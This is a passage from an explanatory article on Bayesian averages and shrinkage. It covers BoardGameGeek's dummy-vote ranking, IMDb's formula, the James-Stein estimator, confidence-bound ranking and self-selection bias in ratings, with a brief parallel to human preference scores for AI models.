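# Bayesian averages and self-selected raters: from BoardGameGeek's ranking to human preference scores for AI models

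## How does BoardGameGeek rank a game that few people have rated?

Scott Alden and Derk Solko founded BoardGameGeek in January 2000 as an online database and forum for board games. Anyone with an account can rate any game from 1 to 10. The site suggests a meaning for each number, from "Awful" at 1 through "Average" at 5 to "Outstanding" at 10, but the *Guide to BoardGameGeek Weightings and Ratings, and How to Find Good Games* warns that some users ignore these suggestions and others have probably never seen them. By January 2022, about 410,000 users had entered 19 million ratings, according to *Diving into BoardGameGeek* (2022). The site turns the ratings into a single ranked list, which matters to buyers because, according to Kotaku Australia, user ratings play a large part in what players choose to buy.

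Sorting games by their mean rating (the sum of a game's ratings divided by the number of ratings) would fill the top of the list with obscure games that have a few very high ratings. A game with a single rating of 10 has a mean of 10, and no game with thousands of ratings can equal it, because someone will have rated it below 10.

The simplest fix is to require a minimum number of ratings, but games with relatively few ratings can still top the list. Recommend.Games' *Reverse engineering the BoardGameGeek ranking*, an analysis from about 2020 by a site that recommends games using BoardGameGeek data, dropped every game with fewer than 100 ratings and sorted the rest by mean. Dungeon Universalis ranked first, and the top five were all very recent games with relatively few ratings. A higher cutoff would have removed these games, but it would also have excluded good games just below it and still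 ranked games just above it by their unadjusted means.

A game's mean is unreliable when few people have rated it, partly because of sampling error, which is random. The mean of ten people's ratings will differ by luck from the mean that a thousand similar people would have produced, and it may be higher or lower. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. Brass: Birmingham is one of the site's highest-ranked games. OpenTabletop's *Rating Model*, a 2026 design document for an open board game database, puts the standard deviation of its ratings (roughly, the typical distance of one rating from the mean) at 1.42 points. The mean of four ratings drawn at random from that pool would typically be off by about 0.7 of a point. With a hundred ratings the figure is 0.14, and with the 57,266 that the game actually had it is less than 0.01.

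More ratings do not reduce selection bias, a systematic error that arises when the people who vote differ from the people the score should describe. Most people who rate a twelve-hour wargame went looking for one. If another 50,000 of them rate it, the mean will reflect more precisely the opinion of people who like twelve-hour wargames, but it will come no closer to the opinion of anyone else.

Both worries apply to the preference scores of AI models. A preference score sums up people's judgements of a model's answers, such as which of two answers they preferred or how many points out of five they gave one answer. Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks AI models by the votes of visitors who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. A newly released model has few votes, so luck may put it too high or too low. Visitors also choose whether to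 come and what to ask, so they may not resemble the much larger number of people who use these models at work or school.

### The formula

BoardGameGeek deals with small numbers of ratings by adding a block of imaginary ratings, called dummy votes, to every game before it takes the mean. Each dummy vote has the value 5.5. The site calls the result the geek rating and sorts its list by it:

geek rating = (sum of ratings + number of dummies × 5.5) / (number of ratings + number of dummies)

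Statisticians call this a Bayesian average. Bayesian statistics starts with an assumption made before seeing the data, called the prior, and revises it as data come in. Here the prior consists of two numbers. The prior mean, 5.5, is the value toward which the formula pulls every score. The prior strength is the number of dummy votes, each of which counts as much as one real vote.

Suppose there are 1,729 dummy ratings, a figure that Recommend.Games calculated when BoardGameGeek held about 17.3 million ratings. Together they add 1,729 × 5.5 = 9,509.5 points to every game's sum. The game with a single rating of 10 now scores (10 + 9,509.5) / 1,730, or 5.503, almost the same as a game that nobody has rated. A game with 200 ratings and a mean of 9.0 scores (1,800 + 9,509.5) / 1,929, or about 5.86. A game with 10,000 ratings scores much higher even with a mean of 8.0, at (80,000 + 9,509.5) / 11,729,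 or about 7.63. The game with a mean of 9.0 would need about 2,700 ratings at that average to match it.

The same formula can be read as a weighted average of the game's own mean and 5.5, in which the game's own mean has a weight of

number of ratings / (number of ratings + number of dummies)

With 200 ratings the weight is about 10%, with 1,729 it is exactly 50%, and with 10,000 it is 85%. This is an example of shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate toward a common value, and moving it further when there is less data. There are statistical methods for calculating how strong the pull should be, but BoardGameGeek does not appear to have used them to choose its number.

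### How outsiders recovered the numbers

Users had to work out most of this for themselves. The nearest thing to an official account is an entry in the site's list of frequently asked questions, quoted in Hoekstra's *ReveRse engineering BoardGameGeek*. It says that the dummy votes have the value 5.5, that there are "currently thought to be 100 votes", and that the real algorithm is secret to prevent manipulation. In about 2017, Hoekstra calculated geek ratings with 100 dummy votes and found that the site was pulling its published ratings much more strongly toward the middle. About 725 dummy votes gave the smallest average error, with results that differed from the published ratings by only 0.012 of a point on average.

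Some three years later Recommend.Games came back to the question with more data. BoardGameGeek publishes the number of ratings, the mean and the geek rating of every game, and Alden had revealed in a podcast interview that the dummy value was 5.5. That leaves one unknown in the formula, and rearranging gives

number of dummies = number of ratings × (mean − geek rating) / (geek rating − 5.5)

Flamme Rouge, a game about bicycle racing, had 10,936 ratings, a mean of 7.562 and a geek rating of 7.266. The geek rating was 0.296 below the mean and 1.766 above 5.5. If each dummy rating is 5.5, BoardGameGeek added 10,936 × 0.296 / 1.766, or about 1,830, dummy ratings.

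Applying the same calculation to other games gives estimates of the number of dummy ratings that range from minus 1.4 million to plus 810,000, with a median of about 1,590. They would all be the same if the published figures followed the formula exactly. The likely reason they differ, as Recommend.Games explains, is that the published mean includes every rating, whereas the geek rating may leave some out because the site counts only those it attributes to regular voters. For Flamme Rouge, the formula with 1,600 dummies would give 7.299 instead of 7.266, and that difference of 0.033 points is enough to shift the estimate by about 230 dummies.

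The method fails for games whose mean is near 5.5, because the divisor is then close to zero. For example, an invented game might have 200 ratings and a published mean of 5.60, but the site might discard ten ratings of 10 as suspicious. The remaining 190 would average 5.37, and adding 1,729 dummy ratings would bring the geek rating to 5.487. Solving the equation with the published figures would then give about minus 1,740 dummy ratings.

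Recommend.Games therefore stopped solving for single games and looked for the number of dummies that best reproduced the whole list, as measured by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation peaked at 0.996 with 1,488 dummies, but it hardly changed between 1,000 and 2,500. The result is therefore strong evidence that the formula has the right form, but only weak evidence about the number of dummies. Minimising the squared error in the scores themselves gave 1,636. When the analysis also let the dummy value vary, the best fit was 5.494 or 5.554, depending on the measure of fit, which agrees well with what Alden had said.

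What settled the number was watching it change. Alden had mentioned, when the site introduced its present method, that the number of dummies would depend on the total number of ratings on the site, but had not said how. The second part of Recommend.Games' *Reverse engineering the BoardGameGeek ranking* repeated the fit on snapshots of the database from about a year and plotted the estimated dummies against the total. The points lay close to a straight line, with one more dummy for every 10,032 ratings that users entered. The obvious inference is that the true figure is 10,000:

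number of dummies = total number of ratings on the site / 10,000

At the time the total was 17,287,904, hence the 1,729 dummies in the examples above.

The rule also explains why careful people got such different answers. Hoekstra's 725 dummies would correspond to about 7.3 million ratings on the site, while the 19 million ratings of January 2022 would give 1,900 dummies. Any figure for the prior strength therefore needs a date. OpenTabletop was still using about 1,500 in 2026, which is almost certainly too low by now. The same document states that BoardGameGeek has never confirmed any parameter, which is a slight overstatement given Alden's two remarks. But the divisor of 10,000 is an inference by outsiders, and the site could change it without telling anyone.

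### Why 5.5, when the average game scores about 7?

The prior mean is usually the average over all items, because a game we know nothing about is probably typical. On BoardGameGeek that would be about 7. Recommend.Games found an average of 7.08 among games with at least 100 ratings, and attributes the high figure to people mostly playing and rating games they like. BoardGameGeek instead uses 5.5 because it is the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10.

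The midpoint of the scale, 5.5, is in practice a deliberately low starting value. Consider an obscure game with 50 ratings averaging 6.5 and a well-known one with 10,000 ratings averaging 7.0. With 1,729 dummy ratings at 7.08, the obscure game would score 7.07 and the well-known one 7.01, so the obscure game would rank higher purely because so few people had rated it. With the dummy ratings at 5.5, the scores are 5.53 and 6.78. BoardGameGeek ranks its whole catalogue, and most games in it have few ratings, so a prior mean of 7.08 would put them all in the middle of the list, above thousands of games that people know and find mediocre.

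The geek rating of a game with few ratings is not a sensible estimate of how good the game is. If 200 people gave a game an average of 9.0, its geek rating would be 5.86, but nobody would expect the next thousand ratings to average that. The score combines a guess about quality and a penalty for obscurity into one number. OpenTabletop objects that the penalty also treats new games and niche games alike. Fifty ratings may be the first week's votes for a future hit, or they may come from everyone who will ever care about a particular wargame. This objection is fair if the list is read as a measure of quality, but it has less force if the list is meant to show people unfamiliar with the games which ones are a safe choice.

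*Bayesian Average Ratings*, an essay on Evan Miller's website, describes another way to keep unknown items low. It adds no artificial down-votes to the prior and instead puts the caution into the loss function, the rule that sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts. Items with imprecise data then rank somewhat below their expected value, and items with plenty of data rank very close to it. This approach is arguably cleaner, since it states the penalty for uncertainty separately instead of lowering the estimate of quality, but it is harder to explain to a user than "we add some votes of 5.5".

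To see how much these choices matter at the top of the list, Recommend.Games recomputed the top ten from about 2020 with a higher dummy value (7.08), with many more dummy ratings (12,014, the number the 250th most-rated game had), and with both changes together.

| Place | About 1,600 dummies at 7.08 | 12,014 dummies at 5.5 | 12,014 dummies at 7.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gloomhaven | Gloomhaven | Gloomhaven |
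| 2 | Pandemic Legacy: Season 1 | Terraforming Mars | Pandemic Legacy: Season 1 |
| 3 | Twilight Imperium (Fourth Edition) | Pandemic Legacy: Season 1 | Terraforming Mars |
| 4 | Brass: Birmingham | Scythe | Scythe |
| 5 | Kingdom Death: Monster | Twilight Struggle | Twilight Struggle |
| 6 | Terraforming Mars | 7 Wonders Duel | Brass: Birmingham |
| 7 | Gloomhaven: Jaws of the Lion | Puerto Rico | Through the Ages |
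| 8 | Gaia Project | The Castles of Burgundy | Star Wars: Rebellion |
| 9 | Through the Ages | Agricola | Great Western Trail |
| 10 | Star Wars: Rebellion | Terra Mystica | 7 Wonders Duel |

Gloomhaven comes first in every column, as it did on the real list. The rest of the list depends heavily on the settings, and the first two columns have only three games in common. The higher dummy value brings in Jaws of the Lion, then new with fewer than 3,000 ratings, and Kingdom Death: Monster, which had a devoted but comparatively small following. With 12,014 dummies at 5.5, a game's own mean gets only a fifth of the weight for a game with 3,000 ratings but more than four fifths for one with 60,000, so the list fills with older favourites such as Puerto Rico and Agricola, both former number ones. The two changes nearly cancel out in the third column, which shares eight of its ten games with BoardGameGeek's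 actual top ten of the time.

How much a ranking should favour an established game over a promising new one depends on what the list is for and can't be worked out from the ratings alone, so none of the columns is the correct one.

### Why an idle game sinks

Since the number of dummies grows with the site, a geek rating can fall without anyone changing their mind about the game. Take again the game with 10,000 ratings averaging 8.0, which scores 7.63 against 1,729 dummies. Suppose that people stop rating it, and that the site grows to 30 million ratings and so to 3,000 dummies. The score becomes (80,000 + 16,500) / 13,000, or about 7.42. Every rating that the game ever received is still there, and the mean is still 8.0. (A game whose mean is below 5.5 drifts slowly upward for the same reason.)

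Under this rule, a game's geek rating depends on its mean and its share of all the ratings on the site. A game with one in every ten thousand ratings has as many real votes as dummies, so its geek rating lies halfway between its mean and 5.5. To keep its score, a game has to gain ratings at the same percentage rate as the site as a whole. The game in the example would need about 17,350 ratings, still averaging 8.0, by the time there were 3,000 dummies. The geek rating is therefore partly a measure of whether people are still discovering a game, even though the formula was meant to control for luck.

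Long-standing users have noticed the result. Opinionated Gamers' *Peak Position, Part 1* (2019) complains of a bias toward newer games and cites Caylus, which was once ranked second on the site but had fallen to 47th by January 2019. The growing number of dummy ratings can be only part of the explanation, as Recommend.Games acknowledges. Hoekstra also found that newer games have higher average ratings, and suspected selection bias, with a game's keenest fans buying it first. Dummy ratings hold a new game back while it has few real ones, so the trend Hoekstra found was somewhat weaker in the geek ratings than in the plain means. Once people stop rating the game, the growing number of dummy ratings starts to lower its geek rating.

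### IMDb's version, and the voters who do not count

IMDb, the film database, long used the same method for its list of the 250 best films. A plug-in that mikhailian wrote for the web publishing system Drupal reproduces the formula:

W = (R × v + C × m) / (v + m)

W is the film's weighted rating, R is the mean of its votes, and v is the number of votes. The prior mean, C, is the mean vote across the whole database, which the plug-in sets at 6.9 by default. The prior strength, m, is the minimum number of votes a film needs to enter the Top 250.

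IMDb thus used the conventional prior mean, where BoardGameGeek used a low one. This was workable because IMDb publishes only the top of its list, so readers don't see obscure films ranked in the middle. IMDb also used m both as the weight of the prior mean and as the minimum number of votes needed to enter the list. A film that has only just qualified therefore has v equal to m, and its own votes make up half of its score. If such a film averages 9.0, its weighted rating is (9.0 + 6.9) / 2, or 7.95. IMDb's entry requirement is stricter than BoardGameGeek's, but its formula is gentler on the films that qualify. IMDb no longer discloses its current formula, so it is uncertain whether it still computes the list this way.

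Both sites stress that only regular voters affect the ranking, and neither discloses what makes a voter regular. The argument for secrecy is that people who know the rule can satisfy it. A publisher, for example, could keep a stock of accounts just active enough to qualify. OpenTabletop argues against secrecy because outsiders cannot check a ranking without knowing which votes went into it, and the same ratings can produce different lists depending on which ones the site removes.

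Dummy votes can't replace filtering, so some filtering is still hard to avoid. OpenTabletop describes an unreleased game whose publisher announced in early 2026 that it would use AI-generated art. Protesters gave it 298 ratings of 1, and defenders responded with 146 ratings of 10. Hardly any of the roughly 480 votes lay in between, and none came from experience of the finished game. The mean was 4.10. OpenTabletop estimates that 1,500 dummy votes would bring the score to about 5.16, which one might expect for a dull but harmless game that people had played. The formula reduced the effect of these votes because there were few of them, and it would have done the same to 480 honest ones.

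A filter can be public, however. Recommend.Games published the weight it gives each user in its own ranking, introduced in 2022. One factor is the base-2 logarithm of the number of months in which the user was active on BoardGameGeek. This is 0 for one month, about 3.6 for twelve months and about 7.9 for twenty years, so a user's influence grows quickly at first and slowly later. The other factor lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the user's ratings follow a bell curve. Someone who has given only 10s gets a 0, so their ratings don't count. This excludes many throwaway accounts, but it must also exclude some honest players who rate only their favourites. The weighting also shifts influence toward people who have spent years recording their plays and who use the whole rating scale. They are probably even less like ordinary board game buyers than the site's other users are.

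## Why does pulling small averages toward a common value reduce error, and how strong should the pull be?

How hard to pull a game's mean toward a common value depends on how much people disagree about the same game and how much games differ from one another. If opinions of a game vary widely, the mean of ten ratings is unreliable. If all games are about equally good, the average over all of them is already a fair guess for any one. The normal model, the simplest statistical description of this situation, expresses both quantities as numbers and gives an exact strength for the pull.

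### Deriving the number of dummy votes

Suppose that every game has a true mean, the average it would reach if everybody who might rate it did so. Individual ratings of a game follow a bell curve around its true mean, with standard deviation σ (sigma). The true means of different games follow another bell curve around a common value m, with standard deviation τ (tau). (From now on m is the prior mean, not the minimum number of votes as in IMDb's formula.) If we estimate a game's true mean by the average of n ratings, the error has variance (the square of the standard deviation) σ²/n. If we guess m without looking at the ratings, the error has variance τ².

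Now give the game's own mean a weight of w and give m the rest. The expected squared error of this weighted average is

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

The first term is noise from the ratings, and the second is the error from treating a game as more ordinary than it is. Raising w increases the noise and reduces the other error. The sum is smallest where w × σ²/n = (1 − w) × τ², and solving for w gives

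w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

This is the weight in BoardGameGeek's formula, with σ²/τ² in place of the number of dummies. The best estimate of a game's true mean is therefore

(n × average + k × m) / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

The prior strength, k, is large when people disagree a lot or games differ little. With this k, the expected squared error is σ²/(n + k), the same as for the plain mean of n + k real ratings. A dummy vote therefore reduces the expected error as much as a real vote does, provided that m and k are right.

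The pull reduces error because it lowers noise while adding only a little bias. Let σ be 1.5 and τ be 0.75, so that k is 4, and let m be 7. Consider a game with four ratings and a true mean of 8. Its plain mean is right on average, but its typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 0.75. The Bayesian average gives equal weight to the plain mean and to 7, so on average it is 7.5, half a point too low, but its noise is only 0.375. Together, bias and noise give a typical error of 0.625, which is lower than the plain mean's 0.75.

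For a game with a true mean of 9, the bias is a full point and the typical error rises to 1.07, so shrinkage makes the estimate worse. With four ratings, shrinkage reduces the typical error only for games whose true means are within 1.3 points of m. About 92% of games fall inside that range if true means follow the bell curve. Shrinkage increases the error for exceptional games, which is a problem for a list meant to find them.

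### Stein's result

The derivation assumes that true means follow a bell curve. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that shrinkage pays even without this assumption, and he and Willard James published a simple formula for it in 1961. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the result and try it on data. Take p unknown means, where p is at least three, and one noisy measurement x of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. Choose any common value c in advance. The James–Stein estimate of each mean is

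c + (1 − (p − 2)/S) × (x − c)

where S is the sum of the squared distances of all the measurements from c. Its total expected squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements whatever the true means are. The raw measurements have a total of p. If every true mean happens to equal c, the total for the James–Stein estimate is only 2, and if the true means lie very far from c, it is barely below p.

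Pulling the measurements toward c helps on average even if the quantities are unrelated, because noise tends to spread measurements out. On average, S is larger by p than the sum of the squared distances of the *true* means from c. The measurements taken together therefore lie too far from c, and pulling them in corrects some of this. A bad choice of c makes S large, and the formula then pulls very little, so the choice does no harm on average.

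Stein's guarantee covers the total and not each item. Baseball shows the difference. Efron and Morris took the batting averages (hits divided by official attempts, called at-bats) of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, and used them to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, to test the method on an extreme case. They rescaled the averages so that sampling error had a variance of about 1 for every player, and pulled them toward the group's average. (Since the data also supply the common value, p − 3 replaces p − 2, and the method needs at least four means.)

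The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, close to the 18 expected from noise alone. Stein's method reduced it to 5.01 and came closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Clemente, who started the season at .400, was estimated at .290 and went on to hit .346. In a group of 18, Stein's method can give one unusual member an expected squared error as much as 4.6 times that of the raw average. Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far an estimate could move from the raw average. One such limit gave Clemente .351 but increased the group's total error.

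The method kept only 20.9% of each player's distance from the group average. Setting 45/(45 + k) equal to 0.209 gives a k of about 170 at-bats. So a prior can deserve nearly four times as much weight as the data if luck is large and the players are similar. Predicting the group average for every player would have given a total error of about 5.7 on the same figures, only slightly worse than Stein's method.

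A second example shows what happens when the pull is too strong. Efron and Morris used 500 simulated runs at each of 17 sample sizes to estimate how often a standard statistical test raises a false alarm. The nominal rate was 5%, and they could compute the true rates exactly. The raw estimates had a total error of 18.9. Pulling them about a third of the way toward 5% reduced this to 10.2, but pulling them all the way to 5% raised it to 23.4. Efron and Morris acknowledge that they chose examples where they expected the method to do well, so gains this large are probably not typical. Stein's theorem guarantees only some gain in expectation.

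### Taking the prior from the data

The method Efron and Morris used on the batting averages estimates from the data how much players differ, so it needs no outside opinion about this. This approach is called empirical Bayes. In their setting, (p − 2)/S estimates the share of the spread among the measurements that is due to noise, and this share is the right amount of pull.

For game ratings, the spread of ratings within each game gives σ, and the average of the games' means gives m. The variance of the games' means is larger than τ² because it also includes sampling error, so subtracting the average of σ²/n across games gives τ².

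Skipping the subtraction can lead to a bad prior. Loaded Dice's 2011 analysis, *Ratings*, covered every game on BoardGameGeek with at least one rating and found that their averages had a standard deviation of 1.56. Using this as τ, with σ at 1.5, would give a k of 0.9, or less than one dummy vote. But many of those averages came from very few people. A game with a single rating has a noise variance of 2.25, nearly as large as the total variance of 2.43 (1.56 squared), so much of the apparent difference between obscure games must be luck.

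The same analysis gives two plausible values for m. The mean of all ratings was 6.82, but the mean of the games' averages was only 5.8, because widely rated games tend to score higher. Most games in the catalogue are obscure, so 5.8 is arguably the better guess for an obscure game. BoardGameGeek's 5.5 looks less harsh compared with 5.8 than with the figure of about 7 for games with at least 100 ratings.

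### Four to nine votes, or 1,729?

If σ is 1.5, k is 3.5 when τ is 0.8 and 9 when τ is 0.5. So if these values are about right, the best prior strength for board games is roughly 4 to 9 dummy votes.

The value of σ fits Brass: Birmingham, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.42. That is only one game, and σ is certainly larger for games that divide opinion. But even if σ were 2, k would be at most 16 over this range of τ.

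*adjusting bgg ratings*, a notebook using data from January 2023, provides better evidence for τ. It covers 17,615 games with at least 50 ratings each. Complexity explains 29% of the variance in the games' average ratings. After adjusting for it, the standard deviation of those averages is 0.73, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 before the adjustment. Sampling error contributes little to this spread because every game has at least 50 ratings. Subtracting the most it could contribute leaves a τ of about 0.84, which gives a k of about 3.

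A narrower selection of games gives a higher k. *MeepleLM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to imitate board game reviewers, reports a standard deviation of 0.51 among the average ratings of 1,717 selected games, which puts k near 9. Two thirds of those games had averages above 7, so the selection leaves out most of the bad ones and understates how much games differ. For the whole catalogue, k is more likely to be at the lower end of the range.

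BoardGameGeek's number is much larger. It was 1,729 when Recommend.Games worked out the rule, and *adjusting bgg ratings* found that about 2,000 fitted best in 2023. For 1,729 to be the best choice with σ at 1.5, τ would have to be 0.036. Nineteen out of twenty games would then have true means within 0.07 points of the average, and the difference in ratings between Gloomhaven and a bad children's game would be almost entirely luck.

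The table gives the typical error of four scores, assuming σ is 1.5, τ is 0.7 and m is 7. The best k is then 4.6, rounded to 5 in the table.

| Number of ratings | Plain mean | 5 dummies at 7 | 1,729 dummies at 7 | 1,729 dummies at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
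| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Adding five dummy ratings reduces the error a great deal for a game with one rating, somewhat for a game with ten and hardly at all for a game with a hundred. With 1,729 dummy ratings of 7, the score of a game with ten ratings is no more accurate than guessing 7 for every game. Moving the dummy ratings to 5.5 adds a large bias, though the bias is smaller if the typical game's true mean is nearer the 5.8 that Loaded Dice found. If the dummy ratings must stay at 5.5 while m is 7, the error is smallest with less than one dummy rating.

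In January 2022, dummy votes outnumbered real ones in the geek rating for roughly nine games in ten. The site's rule gave each game about 1,900 dummy votes, but only 7% of games had more than 2,000 ratings and 44% had fewer than 100, according to *Diving into BoardGameGeek*.

So heavy a prior can't be a best guess about quality. It is a decision to reward games for being widely rated.

### The case for a heavy prior

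A strong pull may still be a good decision because it makes scores harder to manipulate. Suppose a publisher wants to lift an unrated game to a score of 8.5 with fake ratings of 10. With nine dummy ratings of 7, the publisher needs nine accounts, since (90 + 63) / 18 = 8.5. With 1,729 dummy ratings of 5.5, it needs 3,458. One person could create nine accounts in an evening, but several thousand would be expensive and hard to hide.

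Some ratings on BoardGameGeek could be attempts at such manipulation. *Diving into BoardGameGeek* found around 100 games that many users had rated 10 without rating any other game. Some of these users may be honest playtesters, or people who signed up to rate the one game they had tried. One of the games, Goblin Grapple, had 199 ratings averaging 8.11 in the 2023 data. With nine dummy ratings of 7, it would score 8.06. With 2,000 dummy ratings of 5.5, it should have scored 5.74, but its geek rating was 5.51, probably because the site's filter had discarded most of the real ratings. Even without the filter, the 2,000 dummy ratings would have kept the game's high average from distorting the ranking.

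A heavy prior also makes the list more stable. A list that changes with every low rating is not much use to a shopper, even if each change is statistically reasonable. With nine dummies, a game with 30 ratings and a score of 8.5 would lose 0.19 of a point if one more person rated it 1. On the real list in January 2023, 0.19 of a point separated first place from fifth. With 1,729 dummies, one rating of 1 would lower the score of a game with 30 ratings by less than 0.003.

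The most important argument concerns the model's assumption that a game's ratings are random draws from everyone whose opinion counts. HeroScape: Age of Annihilation had 80 ratings averaging 9.47 in the 2023 data. With nine dummy ratings of 7 added, it would score 9.22, well above Gloomhaven, which averaged 8.74 a year earlier. Luck is a poor explanation for such a high average, because the sampling error of 80 ratings is only about 0.17. It is much more likely that the people who rated the game were already fans. The heavy prior kept it far down the list, with a geek rating of 5.54, but would have done so whoever had given those 80 ratings.

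### When shrinkage changes the order

Shrinkage of any strength does not change the ranking if all items have the same number of votes and the same prior, because every score moves the same fraction of the way toward the same value. All 18 baseball players had 45 at-bats, and Stein's method made the predictions much more accurate without changing the players' order.

When sample sizes differ, shrinkage can change the order sharply. Efron and Morris also analysed blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more cases than expected for the ages of its people, but its sample was so small that the standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced the 29% to 3.5%, and the city fell from first place to twelfth. The city in second place had a standard error of only 4 points, so its estimate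 shrank only from 21% to 19%, and it moved to first. For all plausible values of τ, the shrunk estimates were more likely than the raw ones to give the better ordering of the cities.

Different priors can also change the order of items, even when they have equally many votes. In *adjusting bgg ratings*, a game's expected average rises by 0.588 for each step on a five-point scale of complexity, from 5.83 for the simplest games to about 7.60 at level 4. Suppose a party game at level 1 averages 7.4 and a strategy game at level 4 averages 7.2, each from ten ratings. Adding four dummy ratings at each game's expected value gives the party game 6.95 and the strategy game 7.31. These scores better predict the games' averages after more ratings, but they do so by building the site's users' taste for complicated games into the prior, whereas the notebook aimed to remove the effect of complexity from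 the ranking.

The Bayesian average minimises squared error, but the most accurate scores don't always give the best ranking for a particular purpose. Suppose we estimate game A's true mean at 7.9, with a standard error of 0.1, and game B's at 7.8, with a standard error of 0.6. If the aim is to put each pair of games in the more probable order, A comes first. But someone looking for a game with a true mean above 8.5 should try B, which has about a 12% chance of qualifying, while A has practically none. A cautious buyer who wants to avoid anything below 7 should choose A, because B has about a 9% chance of falling below that.

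### Ranking by a lower bound

One alternative is to rank items by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of by a best guess. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. With few votes, the interval is wide and its lower end is far below the mean, so an item needs enough votes as well as a high mean to rank highly.

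For thumbs up or down, the usual choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the share of up-votes among n votes, its lower end is

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Dummy votes are hiding in this formula. The middle of Wilson's interval is the share of up-votes after adding z² votes, half up and half down, which for a 95% interval means just under two of each. The lower bound then subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

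*Ranking Items With Star Ratings* (Miller, 2014) applies the same idea to star ratings. It adds one dummy vote at each of the five star levels, for an average of 3 stars, then computes the mean and variance of all the votes and subtracts 1.65 standard errors from the mean. A product with a single five-star rating scores 2.40. A product with 60 fives, 30 fours and 10 threes scores 4.30, even though its plain mean is lower, at 4.5 instead of 5. On BoardGameGeek's scale, the method would add ten dummy votes averaging 5.5. BoardGameGeek's own dummy votes have the same value, but it uses more than a hundred times as many.

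Miller also calculates how many ratings an item needs to justify showing its average to the nearest half-star. For a 90% interval half a star wide, an item needs about 31 ratings if everyone gives it five stars and 81 if the ratings are spread evenly over the five levels. If half the raters give one star and half give five, it needs 168.

### Putting the caution in the loss function

Ranking by a lower bound requires choosing a confidence level, and nothing in the method justifies 95% over 80% or 99%. In *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller calls his earlier proposal to rank by such a bound a "hack" that works because it roughly matches what people want at the top of a list. His replacement starts from L, the number of times worse it is to rank an item too high than to rank it too low by the same amount. He suggests setting L to 5.

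For up and down votes, the data and a neutral prior give a probability for every possible true share of up-votes. Now consider raising an item's score slightly. If the true share is below the score, the error grows and costs L per unit. If it is above the score, the error shrinks and saves 1 per unit. The best score is the point where these balance, which is where the probability that the true share lies below it equals

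1 / (1 + L)

When L is 5, there is a one in six chance that the true share is below the score. An item with no votes scores 0.17, even though the prior treats every share as equally likely.

| Up-votes | Plain share | Wilson lower bound (95%) | Loss function, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

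Both methods rank these four items in the same order, but with L at 5 the item with ten perfect votes scores almost the same as the one with 90 out of 100. If L were 1, making both kinds of mistake equally bad, the item with ten perfect votes would score 0.94 and come first. The two methods are closely related because any lower bound implies some value of L. The bound in Miller's star method leaves a 5% chance that the true value is lower, which corresponds to an L of 19. The lower end of Wilson's 95% interval leaves a chance of about 2.5%, which corresponds to an L of roughly 39. Someone who uses it is, probably unintentionally, treating an overrated item as about 39 times as bad as an underrated one.

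The same reasoning gives another way to check BoardGameGeek's prior. The geek rating puts a game with 10,000 ratings averaging 8.0 far above one with 200 ratings averaging 9.0, and caution about overrating games that got lucky can't explain that order. With nine dummy ratings of 7, the best guesses for the two games are 8.00 and 8.91, with standard errors of 0.015 and 0.104. The second game falls to the level of the first only if more than ten standard errors are subtracted from each. Under the normal model, this means treating an overrated game as more than a trillion trillion times as bad as an underrated one.

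## What happens to an average when people choose what they rate?

The calculation of the best prior strength treated a game's ratings as random draws from the target population, the people whose opinions the score is supposed to represent. In practice, people have to want a game, get hold of it, play it and then decide to rate it, and most people who dislike that sort of game never want it in the first place. The average therefore describes only the people who rated the game, and it may be far from the average the target population would have given.

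### Who buys, who speaks up and who comes first

People mostly acquire things they expect to like, which raises the average rating. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) call this acquisition bias in *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews*. They also describe underreporting bias, in which people with strong feelings about a product are more likely to review it than people who found it all right. This leaves few ratings in the middle of the scale, but it doesn't change the average if mildly pleased and mildly disappointed buyers stay silent in equal measure. Together, the two biases produce a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings and even fewer in between.

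In an earlier working paper, *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (2007), the same three researchers describe an experiment that took away both choices. They gave 66 students a music CD and asked all of them to rate it, and 60 did. The students' mean rating was 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 for the same CD on Amazon. Of the students, 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, while on Amazon almost half the ratings were fives and 17% were ones.

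The gap of 0.42 stars is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one CD and 60 students, who may differ from Amazon's customers in other ways. The change of shape is harder to explain by these limitations, since if tastes in music were polarised, the students' ratings should have been polarised too.

The working paper also derives what the two filters do to an average. Suppose that opinions of a product follow a bell curve with mean q and standard deviation σ. People buy only if their opinion is above a cutoff p, and buyers post a review only if their opinion is below L or above H. Measure the three cutoffs in standard deviations from q. The average review then exceeds q by

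σ × (φ(p) − φ(L) + φ(H)) / (share of people who post)

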